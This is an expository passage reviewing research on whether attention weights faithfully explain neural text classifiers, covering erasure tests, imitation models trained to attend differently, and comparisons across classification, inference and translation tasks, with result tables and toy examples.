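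If the weights rank sentences correctly, the first column should be much larger than the second, and the second should be close to zero. This roughly holds on IMDb. On Amazon, when only one of the two erasures changed the decision, it was the erasure of the random sentence about a quarter of the time. The worst result was for the sentence-level convolutional model on Yahoo Answers. There, 3.3% of decisions changed only when the top sentence was erased and 2.1% changed only when the random sentence was erased, so attention in that model was not much better than chance at finding a decisive sentence.

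The word-level models look far better by this comparison. With a recurrent encoder on IMDb, erasing the top word alone flipped 14.5% of decisions, and erasing a random word alone flipped 0.1%. The gap is less impressive than it sounds because a random word in a 395-word review usually has a tiny weight, so erasing it was unlikely to change the decision, as Serrano and Smith note in a footnote.

The last column surprised them because neither erasure changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, although these models often had fewer than ten sentences to work with. They suggest that the evidence is often redundant. For example, a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Erasing a single item can't show whether the evidence is redundant or the ranking put the wrong item first, so they then erased items in sets.

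### Erasing down the ranking

If a ranking is good, the items at the top should form a short list that the decision depends on. Serrano and Smith therefore erase items from the top of the ranking downward, rescaling the remaining weights each time, until the decision flips. This is Nguyen's switching point, applied to hidden states instead of deleted words. It too means little without a comparison, so they ran the procedure with four rankings of the same items:

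- by attention weight;
- by gradient, meaning how fast the probability of the predicted class rises as the item's attention weight increases;
- by the product of the attention weight and that gradient;
- at random.

If one of the alternatives flips the decision after fewer erasures, the attention ranking did not start with the items that mattered most.

Serrano and Smith exclude texts for which the decision never changes, even when they erase every item. If the decision survives until one item remains, they erase that too and feed the classifier a vector of zeros. The classifier still assigns this vector to a class, which may be the one it originally chose. They also exclude texts with only one item, because these have only one possible ranking.

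In Model A, erasing "dreadful", then "acting", then "was" raises the output from 0.110 to 0.127, 0.136 and 0.142. Erasing every item leaves the zero vector, which gives exactly 0.5. A positive verdict requires more than 0.5, so the rule excludes the text. If the classifier added a small positive constant to the weighted sum, the same text would count as needing every item erased. In both cases, no real evidence for a positive verdict emerged, so a result close to 100% does not necessarily mean that erasure uncovered any.

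The attention ranking often flipped decisions sooner than the random ranking, so the weights do carry some information. In many of the models with encoders, though, it did much worse than the gradient or the product. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer erasures than attention on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1, even though the gradient ranking ignores the size of the attention weights. At the lowest ratio, attention was still ahead on 38% of the texts where the two differed.

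Decisions also flipped late. In several models the median share of items erased before a flip was at or near 100%, even though the tasks have five or ten classes and neighboring ratings are easy to confuse. Softmax tends to produce a few large weights and a long tail of tiny ones, and the decision often changed only after the erasures had gone deep into the tail. Serrano and Smith consider this a problem even if the ranking is perfect, because nobody can take in an explanation that consists of several hundred words.

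Jain and Wallace's low correlations might partly reflect noise in the ranking of unimportant words, but noise is a less convincing explanation for the erasure results. Serrano and Smith added up how much of the original attention each ranking had erased by the time the decision flipped. For most models, this total was typically lower for the gradient and product rankings than for the attention ranking, by about 0.25 or more. Decisions therefore changed while heavily weighted items were still in place, so the rankings must disagree about the important items as well as the unimportant ones.

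### The top item under each ranking

In an appendix, Serrano and Smith repeat the single-item test with the top item of the gradient ranking and the top item of the product ranking. The table gives the percentage of decisions that erasing the top item flips, averaged from their published figures for the four datasets.

| Items and encoder | Top by attention | Top by gradient | Top by product |
|---|---|---|---|
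| Sentences, recurrent | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Sentences, convolutional | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| Sentences, none | 32 | 37 | 43 |
| Words, recurrent | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Words, convolutional | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Words, none | 19 | 11 | 32 |

In the text, they report that erasing the top gradient item flipped fewer decisions than erasing the top attention item in 14 of the 24 models. From this they infer that the gradient ranking must owe its overall advantage to texts that need several erasures. But their printed percentages show the top gradient item behind in 10 models and ahead in 14, so the two numbers were probably swapped. The inference is still reasonable for the word-level recurrent models, where the top gradient item was behind on three of the four datasets. It isn't needed for the sentence-level models with encoders, where the gradient was ahead from the first erasure on every dataset.

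Nine of the ten models in which attention's top item did better are word-level models. The algebra of erasure suggests that this is because, among hundreds of words, the one with the steepest gradient may have almost no attention weight, so erasing it does almost nothing. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight avoids this problem because the top item needs both a steep gradient and a substantial weight. That item flipped more decisions than attention's top item in all 24 models.

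The largest gap was on Amazon, in the word-level convolutional model. Erasing the top word by attention flipped 8.1% of decisions, while erasing the top word by product flipped 35.4%. So in at least 27% of these reviews, erasing one word was enough to flip the decision, but attention ranked a different word first. This is the cleanest evidence in the study against the attention ranking. Because no flipping set can be smaller than one word, it doesn't depend on how close the alternative rankings come to the true minimum.

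### How small could the set have been?

For larger sets, Serrano and Smith treat the true minimum as unknown because, like Li and colleagues with their sets of words, they can't try every combination. They use the gradient and the product only to show that smaller sets exist, not to establish the smallest one. Attention's shortfall could therefore be larger than they report, but not smaller.

In their particular setting, however, there is an exact shortcut, which they don't use. The hidden states stay fixed and the classifier after the last attention layer is linear. Suppose the model chose class k. Let mᵢ be the margin by which hidden state i, given all the attention, would favor k over some rival class. After erasing a set D, the model still prefers k to that rival as long as

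Σᵢ αᵢmᵢ > 0, summed over the items not in D

Rescaling the weights divides this sum by a positive number, so it can't change the sum's sign. Erasing the items with the largest αᵢmᵢ first lets the rival overtake in the fewest erasures. Repeating this for each rival and keeping the smallest set of erased items gives the true minimum, which takes only nine sorts with ten classes. The shortcut fails for input deletion because every deletion changes the hidden states of the remaining words, so Li and colleagues needed an approximate search.

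The formula also explains why the product ranking does so well. With two classes and no constant term in the classifier, attention weight times gradient is proportional to αᵢmᵢ, so the product ranking always finds the smallest set. With more classes, the gradient is proportional to an average of the margins over all the rivals, weighted by their probabilities, and the product is a close approximation when one rival is much more likely than the others. The product was therefore very likely to win, and the experiment's main finding is how far behind it attention was.

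For single items, it is also practical to test every possible erasure, since this takes only one extra run per item. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) did this in *Reading Why* by deleting input words from pairs of sentences, using a small transformer with an unusual design in which word scores add up exactly to the output. In 53% of pairs, there was at least one word whose deletion changed the answer. Deleting the word with the top score changed it in 44%, so the top-ranked word was decisive in most of the pairs that had a decisive word. A percentage like Serrano and Smith's 8.1% is much easier to interpret alongside the percentage of cases in which erasing at least one item on its own changes the decision.

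### Evidence for and against the decision

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish an item that supports the decision from one that opposes it. Erasing an opposing item makes the model more confident and delays the flip. The gradient ranking puts supporting items first and opposing items last. With two classes, no constant term, and at least one hidden state that favors the other class, erasing items in this order always flips the decision before the last item is erased. Erasing them by attention weight might not, because the last item left may be a supporting one with a tiny weight.

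In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the item with the highest score and checked whether the model became more confident in its prediction. On Yelp reviews, this happened 31% of the time when the scores were attention weights and 2% of the time when they were attention times gradient. In one example, a review mentioned both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model predicted that it was negative. Attention marked both phrases as important but couldn't show which one supported the prediction.

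The sign accounts for only part of the gradient's advantage. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by the sign of the gradient alone, the rate fell from 31% to 16%, and it fell to 15% when they used the gradient's size without its sign. These rates average three ways of removing an item (deleting it, zeroing its attention weight, and replacing it with a placeholder), so they don't measure the effect of zeroing attention weights alone.

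Serrano and Smith recognize that their flip tests define importance strictly, in terms of the class the model chose. Someone could reasonably read a heatmap as showing the strongest evidence for or against the decision. ΔJS is closer to that reading because it counts a change in any direction. Attention did better on this measure, where the top item nearly always had at least as much effect as a random one. But people who use a heatmap to explain a decision usually take the highlighted words to be the reasons for it. On that reading, an item that opposes the decision doesn't belong at the top, so the flip tests are fair.

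### How far the encoder reaches

The number of erasures needed to change a decision depended heavily on the encoder. Among the word-level models, decisions changed after far fewer erasures with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and after fewer still with no encoder. In the word-level Amazon model without an encoder, only 12.4% of reviews needed more than half their words erased, even under the slowest of the four rankings.

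Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words over the hidden states of many others. Other researchers had already found that recurrent encoders in machine translation can shift a word's signal to a neighboring position, so that the attention weights appear to be off by one. In the toy example, model A corresponds to the recurrent case. Its encoder has copied the negative evidence everywhere, so erasing "dreadful" only moves the output to 0.127. Model B corresponds to a model without an encoder, which must keep the evidence at the word's own position, so the same erasure flips its decision.

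The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller in the sentence-level models. This fits the explanation, because in a review of four or five sentences, a convolution over a sentence and its neighbors already covers most of the text.

Attention also compared better with the other rankings when the model had no encoder. It was about as good as the gradient, or better, at finding small sets of items whose erasure changes the decision, though the product of the two was often better than either. In the word-level version, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, erasing a word's attention weight amounts to deleting the word from the input, so the result applies to words and not only to hidden states.

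Serrano and Smith point out that random rankings also flipped decisions sooner in most of the models without an encoder, especially on Amazon. Those models are more brittle in general, so some of the early flips are not due to attention identifying the items that matter. The number of erasures depends on both how sturdy the decision is and how good the ranking is, and only a comparison of rankings within the same model can separate the two.

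### Redundant evidence as an alternative

The decision may change only after many items are erased because the encoder has copied information across hidden states, or because the text contains several reasons that are each sufficient for the decision. The second explanation could also account for Jain and Wallace's alternative heatmaps. Attention erasure can't show which explanation is correct, because it acts only on the hidden states.

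The encoders all process the same reviews, with the same redundant phrases, so redundancy in the text can't by itself explain why decisions flip so much later in the recurrent models. It also doesn't explain why, in the same model and on the same text, ranking items by gradient gives smaller decision-flipping sets than ranking them by attention. Redundancy may well explain much of the rest, such as why many sentence-level decisions don't change when the top sentence is erased.

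In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) ran both flip tests by deleting words from the input, as a baseline for their own method. They used five of Jain and Wallace's datasets and the same three rankings as Serrano and Smith. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of decisions that flipped when they deleted the top word, and the second is the average percentage of words they had to delete to flip a decision.

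| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 6.2 / 56 | 6.5 / 44 | 8.3 / 44 |
| GRU | 6.2 / 57 | 6.3 / 46 | 8.3 / 43 |
| Convolutional | 9.3 / 45 | 10.1 / 30 | 13.9 / 27 |
| Each word separately | 8.0 / 41 | 9.8 / 21 | 13.7 / 17 |

The main pattern stays the same when the method changes. The product is the best ranking or ties for best, attention is the worst, and more items must be erased to change the decision when the encoder is recurrent. Li and colleagues had noticed something similar in sample hotel reviews, where they had to delete more words to change the decision of a bidirectional LSTM than that of a network with attention over both words and sentences.

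The details fit the copying explanation less well. The encoder can't copy a deleted word, yet it still took more deletions to change the recurrent models' decisions. This may be because all three rankings score hidden states, which may be poor guides to individual words after an LSTM has mixed information from them. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried integrated gradients, which scores the input words themselves by adding up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Averaged over their datasets and two types of attention, the LSTM's decisions changed after 33% of the words were erased in this order, compared with 56% when attention set the order. The 33% is still about twice the 17% required with the product ranking when the encoder processed each word separately. Recurrent models' decisions may therefore be harder to change by erasing words, or none of these rankings may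 find the smallest sets of words whose erasure would change them.

Attention also did poorly with the encoder that processes each word separately. Ranking by attention required deleting 41% of the words to change the decision, against 21% for ranking by gradient. Serrano and Smith had found the two about equal in their models without encoders. The discrepancy may have several causes, since the studies differ in datasets, architectures and number of classes, but it is still a reason not to attribute all of attention's poor performance to the encoder. For each of the four encoders, attention required deleting 19 to 26 percentage points more of the text than the best available ranking, and the gap was no smaller for the encoder that processes words separately.

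### Limits and later uses

Serrano and Smith studied only text classification, partly because a classifier with five classes doesn't change its answer easily, so a change is informative. A language model or translation system chooses among tens of thousands of words at each step, and nearly any erasure might change its choice, so the same test would need a different threshold. Serrano and Smith also tested only the last attention layer, and only attention that produces a single weighted average per text. Transformers have many layers with several sets of weights in each, so the result may not apply to them.

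Within those limits, they conclude that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of what it weights but is not a fail-safe indicator. That is a fair description of their data. Elsewhere they claim more strongly that attention, as an importance ranking, "fails to explain model decisions". The stronger claim fits the recurrent word-level models better than those without an encoder, where attention was competitive with the gradient.

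Both flip tests have since become standard. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists them among its measures of faithfulness. It defines the first as the share of decisions that flip when the top token is removed from the input, and the second as the fraction of input tokens that must be removed to flip a decision. These versions test whether attention ranks words by importance, rather than hidden states, which is a higher standard that Serrano and Smith deliberately avoided.

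Other researchers have erased the most attended items without comparing attention with other rankings. *CVTA* (2026) presents a model that predicts irregular time series, such as measurements taken at uneven intervals. To check its attention weights, the researchers zeroed the three most attended variables, rescaled the rest and measured the change in prediction error, then did the same with the three least attended. Erasing the least attended variables had almost no effect, and the researchers concluded that the weights are faithful. But an item with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to a weighted average, so erasing it would have had little effect in nearly any model, including those whose rankings Serrano and Smith found inadequate. A harder test would be to erase three other variables, chosen by gradient for instance, and see whether the prediction changes more than it does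 when the three most attended are erased.

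## The reply that attention is not "not explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter first answered Jain and Wallace in a blog post. Jain and Wallace joined the online discussion that followed, revised their paper to address some of the criticism, and thanked both critics in the acknowledgements. The full reply, published later in 2019, responds to the revised version.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison of attention with gradient and leave-one-out scores convincing, but they objected to the conclusions that Jain and Wallace drew from shuffled and adversarial weights. They also proposed four tests, which they ran on BiLSTM classifiers with six of the seven two-class datasets. They left out the drug-reaction tweets, some of which had disappeared from Twitter.

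### Two objections to altered weights

A trained layer computes the attention weights from the hidden states. Training adjusts this layer together with the encoder and the classifier, so each part depends on how the others work. Jain and Wallace changed the weights independently of the layer. In the toy sentence "the acting was dreadful", an experimenter can enter 0.6 for "the". The trained layer could produce that weight only if its parameters v and W₁ had different values, and those values would change the attention in other reviews too. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace found alternative weights but no alternative model that would produce them. The adversarial search also started afresh on every text, so its solution for one review did not constrain its solution for the next.

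Their other objection would apply even if such a model existed. They argue that a heatmap offers one possible explanation, so a second explanation doesn't make the first false. They also find such alternatives unsurprising in a two-class model, whose output depends on a single number. Shuffling had much more effect on the CNN questions, where the model chooses among many possible answers.

This second objection works better for claims about hidden states than for claims about words, although readers of a heatmap see only the words. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", two heatmaps could each highlight a sufficient reason for the verdict. But in Jain and Wallace's example, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and nobody would accept the word "was" as another reason to call a review negative. The hidden state at "was" could still be a good reason if the encoder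 had copied the evidence there.

Jain and Wallace's revised paper touches on both objections, in its caveats about unlikely weights and multiple explanations.

### Doing without learned attention

For the first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network with uniform attention, so that every hidden state in a text had the same weight. If learned attention matters for a task, this should lower the F1 score considerably.

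| Dataset | F1, learned attention | F1, uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On 20 Newsgroups, the difference is about three of the 334 test posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case. They write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so the fact that the weights are easy to change on these tasks is not evidence about attention in general. Bastings and Filippova note that uniform weights harm translation far more than they harm these tasks.

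20 Newsgroups is also where Jain and Wallace found some of their lowest correlations between attention and gradients, so some of their strongest evidence against attention as explanation comes from a task that hardly needs attention. But AG News needs it even less, and its correlations are typical of the other datasets, so the low correlations can't be entirely because the task doesn't need attention.

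The encoder in the uniform model was trained with uniform weights, so a good score shows that a network can learn the task without weighting some words more than others. It doesn't show that the original network makes no use of its own attention weights. F1 also counts only decisions, so it would not register the clear effect of attention in toy model B. If an experimenter gives all four words of the toy sentence equal weight, both toy models still classify the sentence as negative. However, model B's output moves from 0.085 to 0.274, while model A's moves only from 0.110 to 0.122.

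### Eight random seeds

Training a network twice from different random starting values can produce different heatmaps for the same text. Jain and Wallace had not measured this variation, so readers could not tell how unusual their adversarial heatmaps were. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the main model with eight random seeds and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the resulting attention weights and the original ones.

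On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable across random seeds, so chance variation in training can't account for very different adversarial heatmaps there. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a great deal from seed to seed. Jain and Wallace found that they could change the weights almost freely for this class, but that result is less striking if retraining alone changes them about as much.

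The variation is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the heatmaps. A doctor who asks why the model found no diabetes would see different words highlighted depending on the seed. Each heatmap could still be faithful, because each seed also produces different hidden states, and the attention may correctly reflect how that model combines them. But the heatmap would then explain one trained network and reveal little about the patient's notes.

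### Attention weights as guides for another model

The third test puts the LSTM's attention weights into a simpler network, built like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. The experimenters supply the weights for each text in both training and testing. The network has no access to neighboring words, so it does well only if the weights favor words that are informative on their own. The table gives its F1 scores with four kinds of weights. The last row uses weights from the models, described below, that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original predictions with different attention.

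| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitation model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also beat the full LSTM with uniform attention, though only by 0.002 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the weights contain a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on one particular model. This is good evidence that trained attention is not arbitrary.

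The adversarial weights did very badly on IMDb and SST, where a classifier that called every text positive would score about 0.67. But they did better than uniform weights on Diabetes and as well as the LSTM's weights on Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the Anemia result to the large share of positive examples and the few telltale words in the notes, which make the original attention hard to replace. The imitation model's attention was also closer to the original on Anemia than on the other datasets.

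The test measures how well a second, simple network predicts the correct labels, so the weights' usefulness as guides doesn't establish that they are faithful to the LSTM. A person who had never seen the LSTM could mark the words that indicate the label, and those marks would probably make good guides too. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels in any test of faithfulness, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The weights may also give the simple network some context. The LSTM processes the whole review before it computes them, so it could put little weight on "good" in "not good".

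Attention weights can also be faithful to their own model and still be poor guides for a simpler one. Suppose an imitation of toy model B has an encoder that moves the evidence score of −4 from "dreadful" to "was", and an attention layer that puts 0.6 on "was" and 0.1 on "dreadful". Its output is still 0.085, and its attention correctly picks out the hidden state that determines the output. A simple network guided by the same weights would get no useful evidence from the word "was". With model B's evidence scores, its output would be 0.406. The weights guide it poorly because it lacks the encoder that moved the score to "was".

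The two sides later used this distinction together. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), all four researchers used attention weights from one model to select a short extract from each text, then trained a second model on the extracts alone. On SST, extracts of 20% of the words gave an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the full text and at most 0.70 when gradients selected the words. The extract is a faithful account of the second model's input because that model received nothing else. The researchers state that the attention weights need not be faithful to the first model, and that it is misleading to present a heatmap of weights over hidden states as an explanation in terms of words.

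### A model trained to imitate another

The fourth test meets the demand that Wiegreffe and Pinter had made of Jain and Wallace. They trained a complete new model, a, to give the same predictions as the original model, b, while attending to different positions. For each text, the loss is

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Training minimizes this loss, so the first term rewards similar outputs and the second rewards different attention weights. The constant λ, which sets the balance between them, can be very small because the KL term has no upper limit. If the imitation model moves all its attention to a word that originally had a weight of 0.0001, the KL term is about 9.2, while the total variation distance (TVD) can't exceed 1.

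The new model must use one set of parameters for every text, so its attention weights cannot be optimized separately for each review. It has more freedom than Jain and Wallace's search in another respect, because it can also change its encoder and therefore the hidden states.

For each dataset, the table shows the most accurate imitation model with an average JSD above 0.4. For comparison, moving all the attention in the toy sentence to "acting" gives a JSD of 0.42.

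| Dataset | F1, original | F1, imitation | Average TVD | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

The models therefore stayed accurate despite a large change in attention. Most of the small differences in output were present without that change. When λ was zero and training rewarded only matching predictions, the average TVD was already between 0.008 and 0.032. Also rewarding attention that differed from the original added at most 0.009.

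The appendix contains results that favor Jain and Wallace even more. On IMDb, another imitation model reached an average JSD of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. With a larger λ, the JSD rose to 0.691, almost the maximum, and F1 was still 0.888. A classifier can evidently learn to judge film reviews while attending to almost entirely different positions. On Diabetes, F1 fell to 0.645 at the same distance, well below the 0.706 achieved with uniform attention.

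Other results favor Wiegreffe and Pinter. With λ at zero, the average JSD from the original attention was only 0.04 to 0.10, although nothing in the loss rewarded similar weights. The models could learn very different attention, but only when trained to do so. For the same change in attention, the imitation models' outputs also changed more than those in Jain and Wallace's search, so Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier result a considerable exaggeration. For patients with diabetes, predictions began to worsen almost as soon as the attention changed.

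"Attention is not not Explanation" illustrates the difference between the two methods with an IMDb review that praises "brilliant and moving performances". The text-by-text search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the imitation model gave several words more than 0.1 each. All the models scored this review above 0.998, and with scores that high, either method can change the attention weights substantially with little effect on the score.

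The guide weights came from imitation models with λ fixed at 0.001, not from the models in the table. The 0.700 on IMDb was therefore obtained with weights from a model that had a JSD of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.905. On Diabetes, the model that supplied the weights had an F1 of only 0.690, so its weights were not a rival explanation from an equally good classifier.

### What the imitation models concede

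Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that their imitation models confirm Jain and Wallace's suspicion for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who wants the one true account of how a model connects inputs to outputs. They distinguish this aim from offering a plausible rationale, which need not be unique, so alternative heatmaps do not refute it. However, only human judges can evaluate such a rationale, and Jain and Wallace had not used any. If an explanation must instead identify what was responsible for the output, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternatives count against it. Their first objection applies under both definitions, but their second is much weaker under the definition Jain and Wallace were using.

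In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, an article for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) decline to give a general verdict on attention and recommend testing it separately for each task.

Bastings and Filippova take the imitation result as a sign that attention is not always faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this conclusion assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be wrong about at least one of them.

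The assumption is open to doubt. Two programs can sort a list correctly by different procedures, and accurate descriptions of them would then differ. An imitation model has its own encoder, so its heatmap and the original's could both be faithful. The experiment shows that correct predictions do not require one particular pattern of attention. It does not show whether the original model depended on its own pattern, which would require a test on that model. Detaching the weights has its faults, but it keeps the original model.

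Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse the assumption, and they doubt the value of such counterexamples in any case, because any explanation that simplifies a model loses information and must fail on some inputs. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results differ between Diabetes and AG News, and they fit this proposal better than they fit the general claim in either paper's title. Bibal and colleagues recount that later work trained models whose attention understated how much the models relied on certain words.

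### Does the objection reach attention erasure?

Serrano and Smith also changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, in a model they had already trained. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the trained attention layer could not have produced the weights they used. Taken literally, the detachment objection applies to their tests too.

The objection about detached attention weights is weaker against erasure tests because Serrano and Smith used erasure to compare several rankings within one model, not to present the altered weights as a rival explanation. The gradient ranking went through the same artificial procedure as the attention ranking, so a defender of attention would have to show that detachment favors the gradient. The objection that a second explanation doesn't refute the first doesn't apply to erasure, since the experiment doesn't produce a second heatmap.

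Long sequences of erasures still need careful interpretation. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, point out that a hidden state with a tiny attention weight receives only a tiny correction during training. Once an experimenter has erased the top few hundred words, the decision depends on hidden states that had little influence on what the classifier learned. This is less of a problem for single erasures that flip a decision, because most of the original weighted average usually remains.

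Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, generalize the detachment objection into an argument about causes and apply it to both experiments. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's theory, in which a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome. The change has to be surgical, leaving other relevant variables as they were. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, an experimenter must hold B constant to isolate the direct effect.

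Grimsley and colleagues argue that no one can do this with attention, because the attention layer is only one part of a system and depends on the layers before it. They conclude that attention weights alone can never causally explain a prediction. They don't infer this from the adversarial heatmaps, which they think might conceivably reflect real causal relationships that people find counterintuitive. They recommend looking for other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones like the proof that no walk through Königsberg could cross each of its bridges exactly once.

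For hidden states, the argument goes too far. The network computes the attention weights after the hidden states, so changing a weight does not affect them, and both experiments held them constant. In the related causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an intervention by definition cuts a variable off from its usual causes. Detachment is therefore acceptable in an experiment on what the weights do, though it is a fault if the new weights are supposed to be an explanation that the model might have produced.

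The argument is stronger against changing a single weight. Erasing "dreadful" and rescaling raises the weights on the other three words, but skipping the rescaling would give the classifier unfamiliar input. The argument also holds for words, since changing a word's weight tests only a small part of the word's influence.

### Attention and informative hidden states

Wen and colleagues checked whether attention favors the hidden states that contain the most information about the output. They measured this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They ranked the hidden states in each test text by attention weight, grouped states of the same rank across the dataset, and estimated each group's mutual information with the model's output. To make the estimate possible, they sorted the hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters of similar vectors.

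For BiLSTMs with additive attention, the two rankings agreed closely, with an average τ of 0.92 on a version of the measure that penalizes disagreements near the top more heavily. Agreement was much weaker for scaled dot-product attention, the form used in transformers, averaging 0.45 across three kinds of encoder. It was also poor when the attention weights were nearly equal, so small differences in a heatmap's shading may mean little.

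Wen and colleagues then repeated the measurement on classifiers trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitation loss. Attention had moved by an average JSD of 0.19 to 0.66, depending on the dataset, but τ fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. The imitation models' attention had shifted to other hidden states that were informative about the output. Either the encoders had moved the evidence to new positions, or several positions had held it from the start. Together with the weights' poor performance as guides, this suggests that an imitation model can attend to an informative hidden state at an uninformative word.

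The high correlations describe whole datasets, so they are compatible with Serrano and Smith's results. Top-ranked states can be the most informative on average even if, in many individual reviews, erasing a lower-ranked state would do more to change the decision. Some correlation is also likely anyway, because the output depends more on hidden states with large weights. A hidden state may also be informative about the output without influencing it much, for instance if the encoder copied the same evidence to many positions.

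Wen and colleagues note that their analysis connects the output only to hidden states, so it does not show which input words mattered. They also tried to train imitation models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence entails another, but the method did not produce different attention.

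## Why results differ between classification, inference and translation

Wen and colleagues' failure with question answering and entailment fits an earlier argument that researchers had been testing attention on the wrong tasks. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues point out that most of the evidence against attention came from classifying single texts, where models hardly need it. They contend that the weights do explain predictions when a model has to relate two texts or write a new one.

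The earlier evidence was not limited to classification, since Jain and Wallace also tested entailment and question answering. They left out translation, where they thought people want explanations less often. So the disagreement is also about why results differ between tasks.

### Attention as a gate

A gating unit multiplies each part of a signal by a number that sets how much of it passes. Vashishth and colleagues start from a known form of it:

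f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here X is the set of input vectors, f transforms them, g computes scores from the same vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If f leaves the hidden states unchanged, g is the attention layer's scoring function, and a softmax replaces σ, the formula gives the attention layer of a single-text classifier without its final sum. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that the weights in such a classifier "cannot be interpreted as attention" and do not reflect the model's reasoning. In a pair task the scores also depend on a second text, and in translation they depend on the state of the decoder, the part of the network that produces the output. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention therefore does not reduce to a gate in either task.

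The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A gate that passes a lot from one position and little from another still ranks the positions, and that ranking may be good or bad. A second text also changes the formula less than the argument requires:

Single text: eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + b)

Pair of texts: eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

In the second line, q is the encoder's final state for the other text. For any one pair, W₂q is a fixed vector that replaces b, so the layer is still a gate, and the other text determines its setting.

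The formula also cannot explain why single-text tasks differ from one another. The formula is the same for AG News, where Wiegreffe and Pinter found that models hardly need attention, and for the diabetes task, where attention clearly helps.

Adding a second text changes the information in the weights. A single-text classifier computes its weights from hidden states, and it receives the average of those states anyway. In a pair task, the weights contain information about a text that the classifier may not be able to access any other way.

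### Accuracy with altered weights

Vashishth and colleagues measured how much performance models lose when their attention weights are uniform, random or permuted. The table gives their results for additive attention. It omits random weights, which had much the same effect as uniform ones. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the two translation datasets at the bottom, which use BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with a reference translation.

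| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Permuted in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
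| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Vashishth and colleagues put the average relative loss from training with uniform weights at 0.1% for single texts, compared with about 50% for text pairs and translation. Their detailed results give a loss of about 0.6% for single texts, which is still far smaller than for the other tasks.

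Altering attention weights can still reduce accuracy on single texts. Permuting them reduced accuracy by 7.8 points on Yelp, and by 10.7 points in a hierarchical network on the same dataset. Individual decisions can also change while accuracy stays the same, if a permutation spoils one correct answer and corrects one wrong answer.

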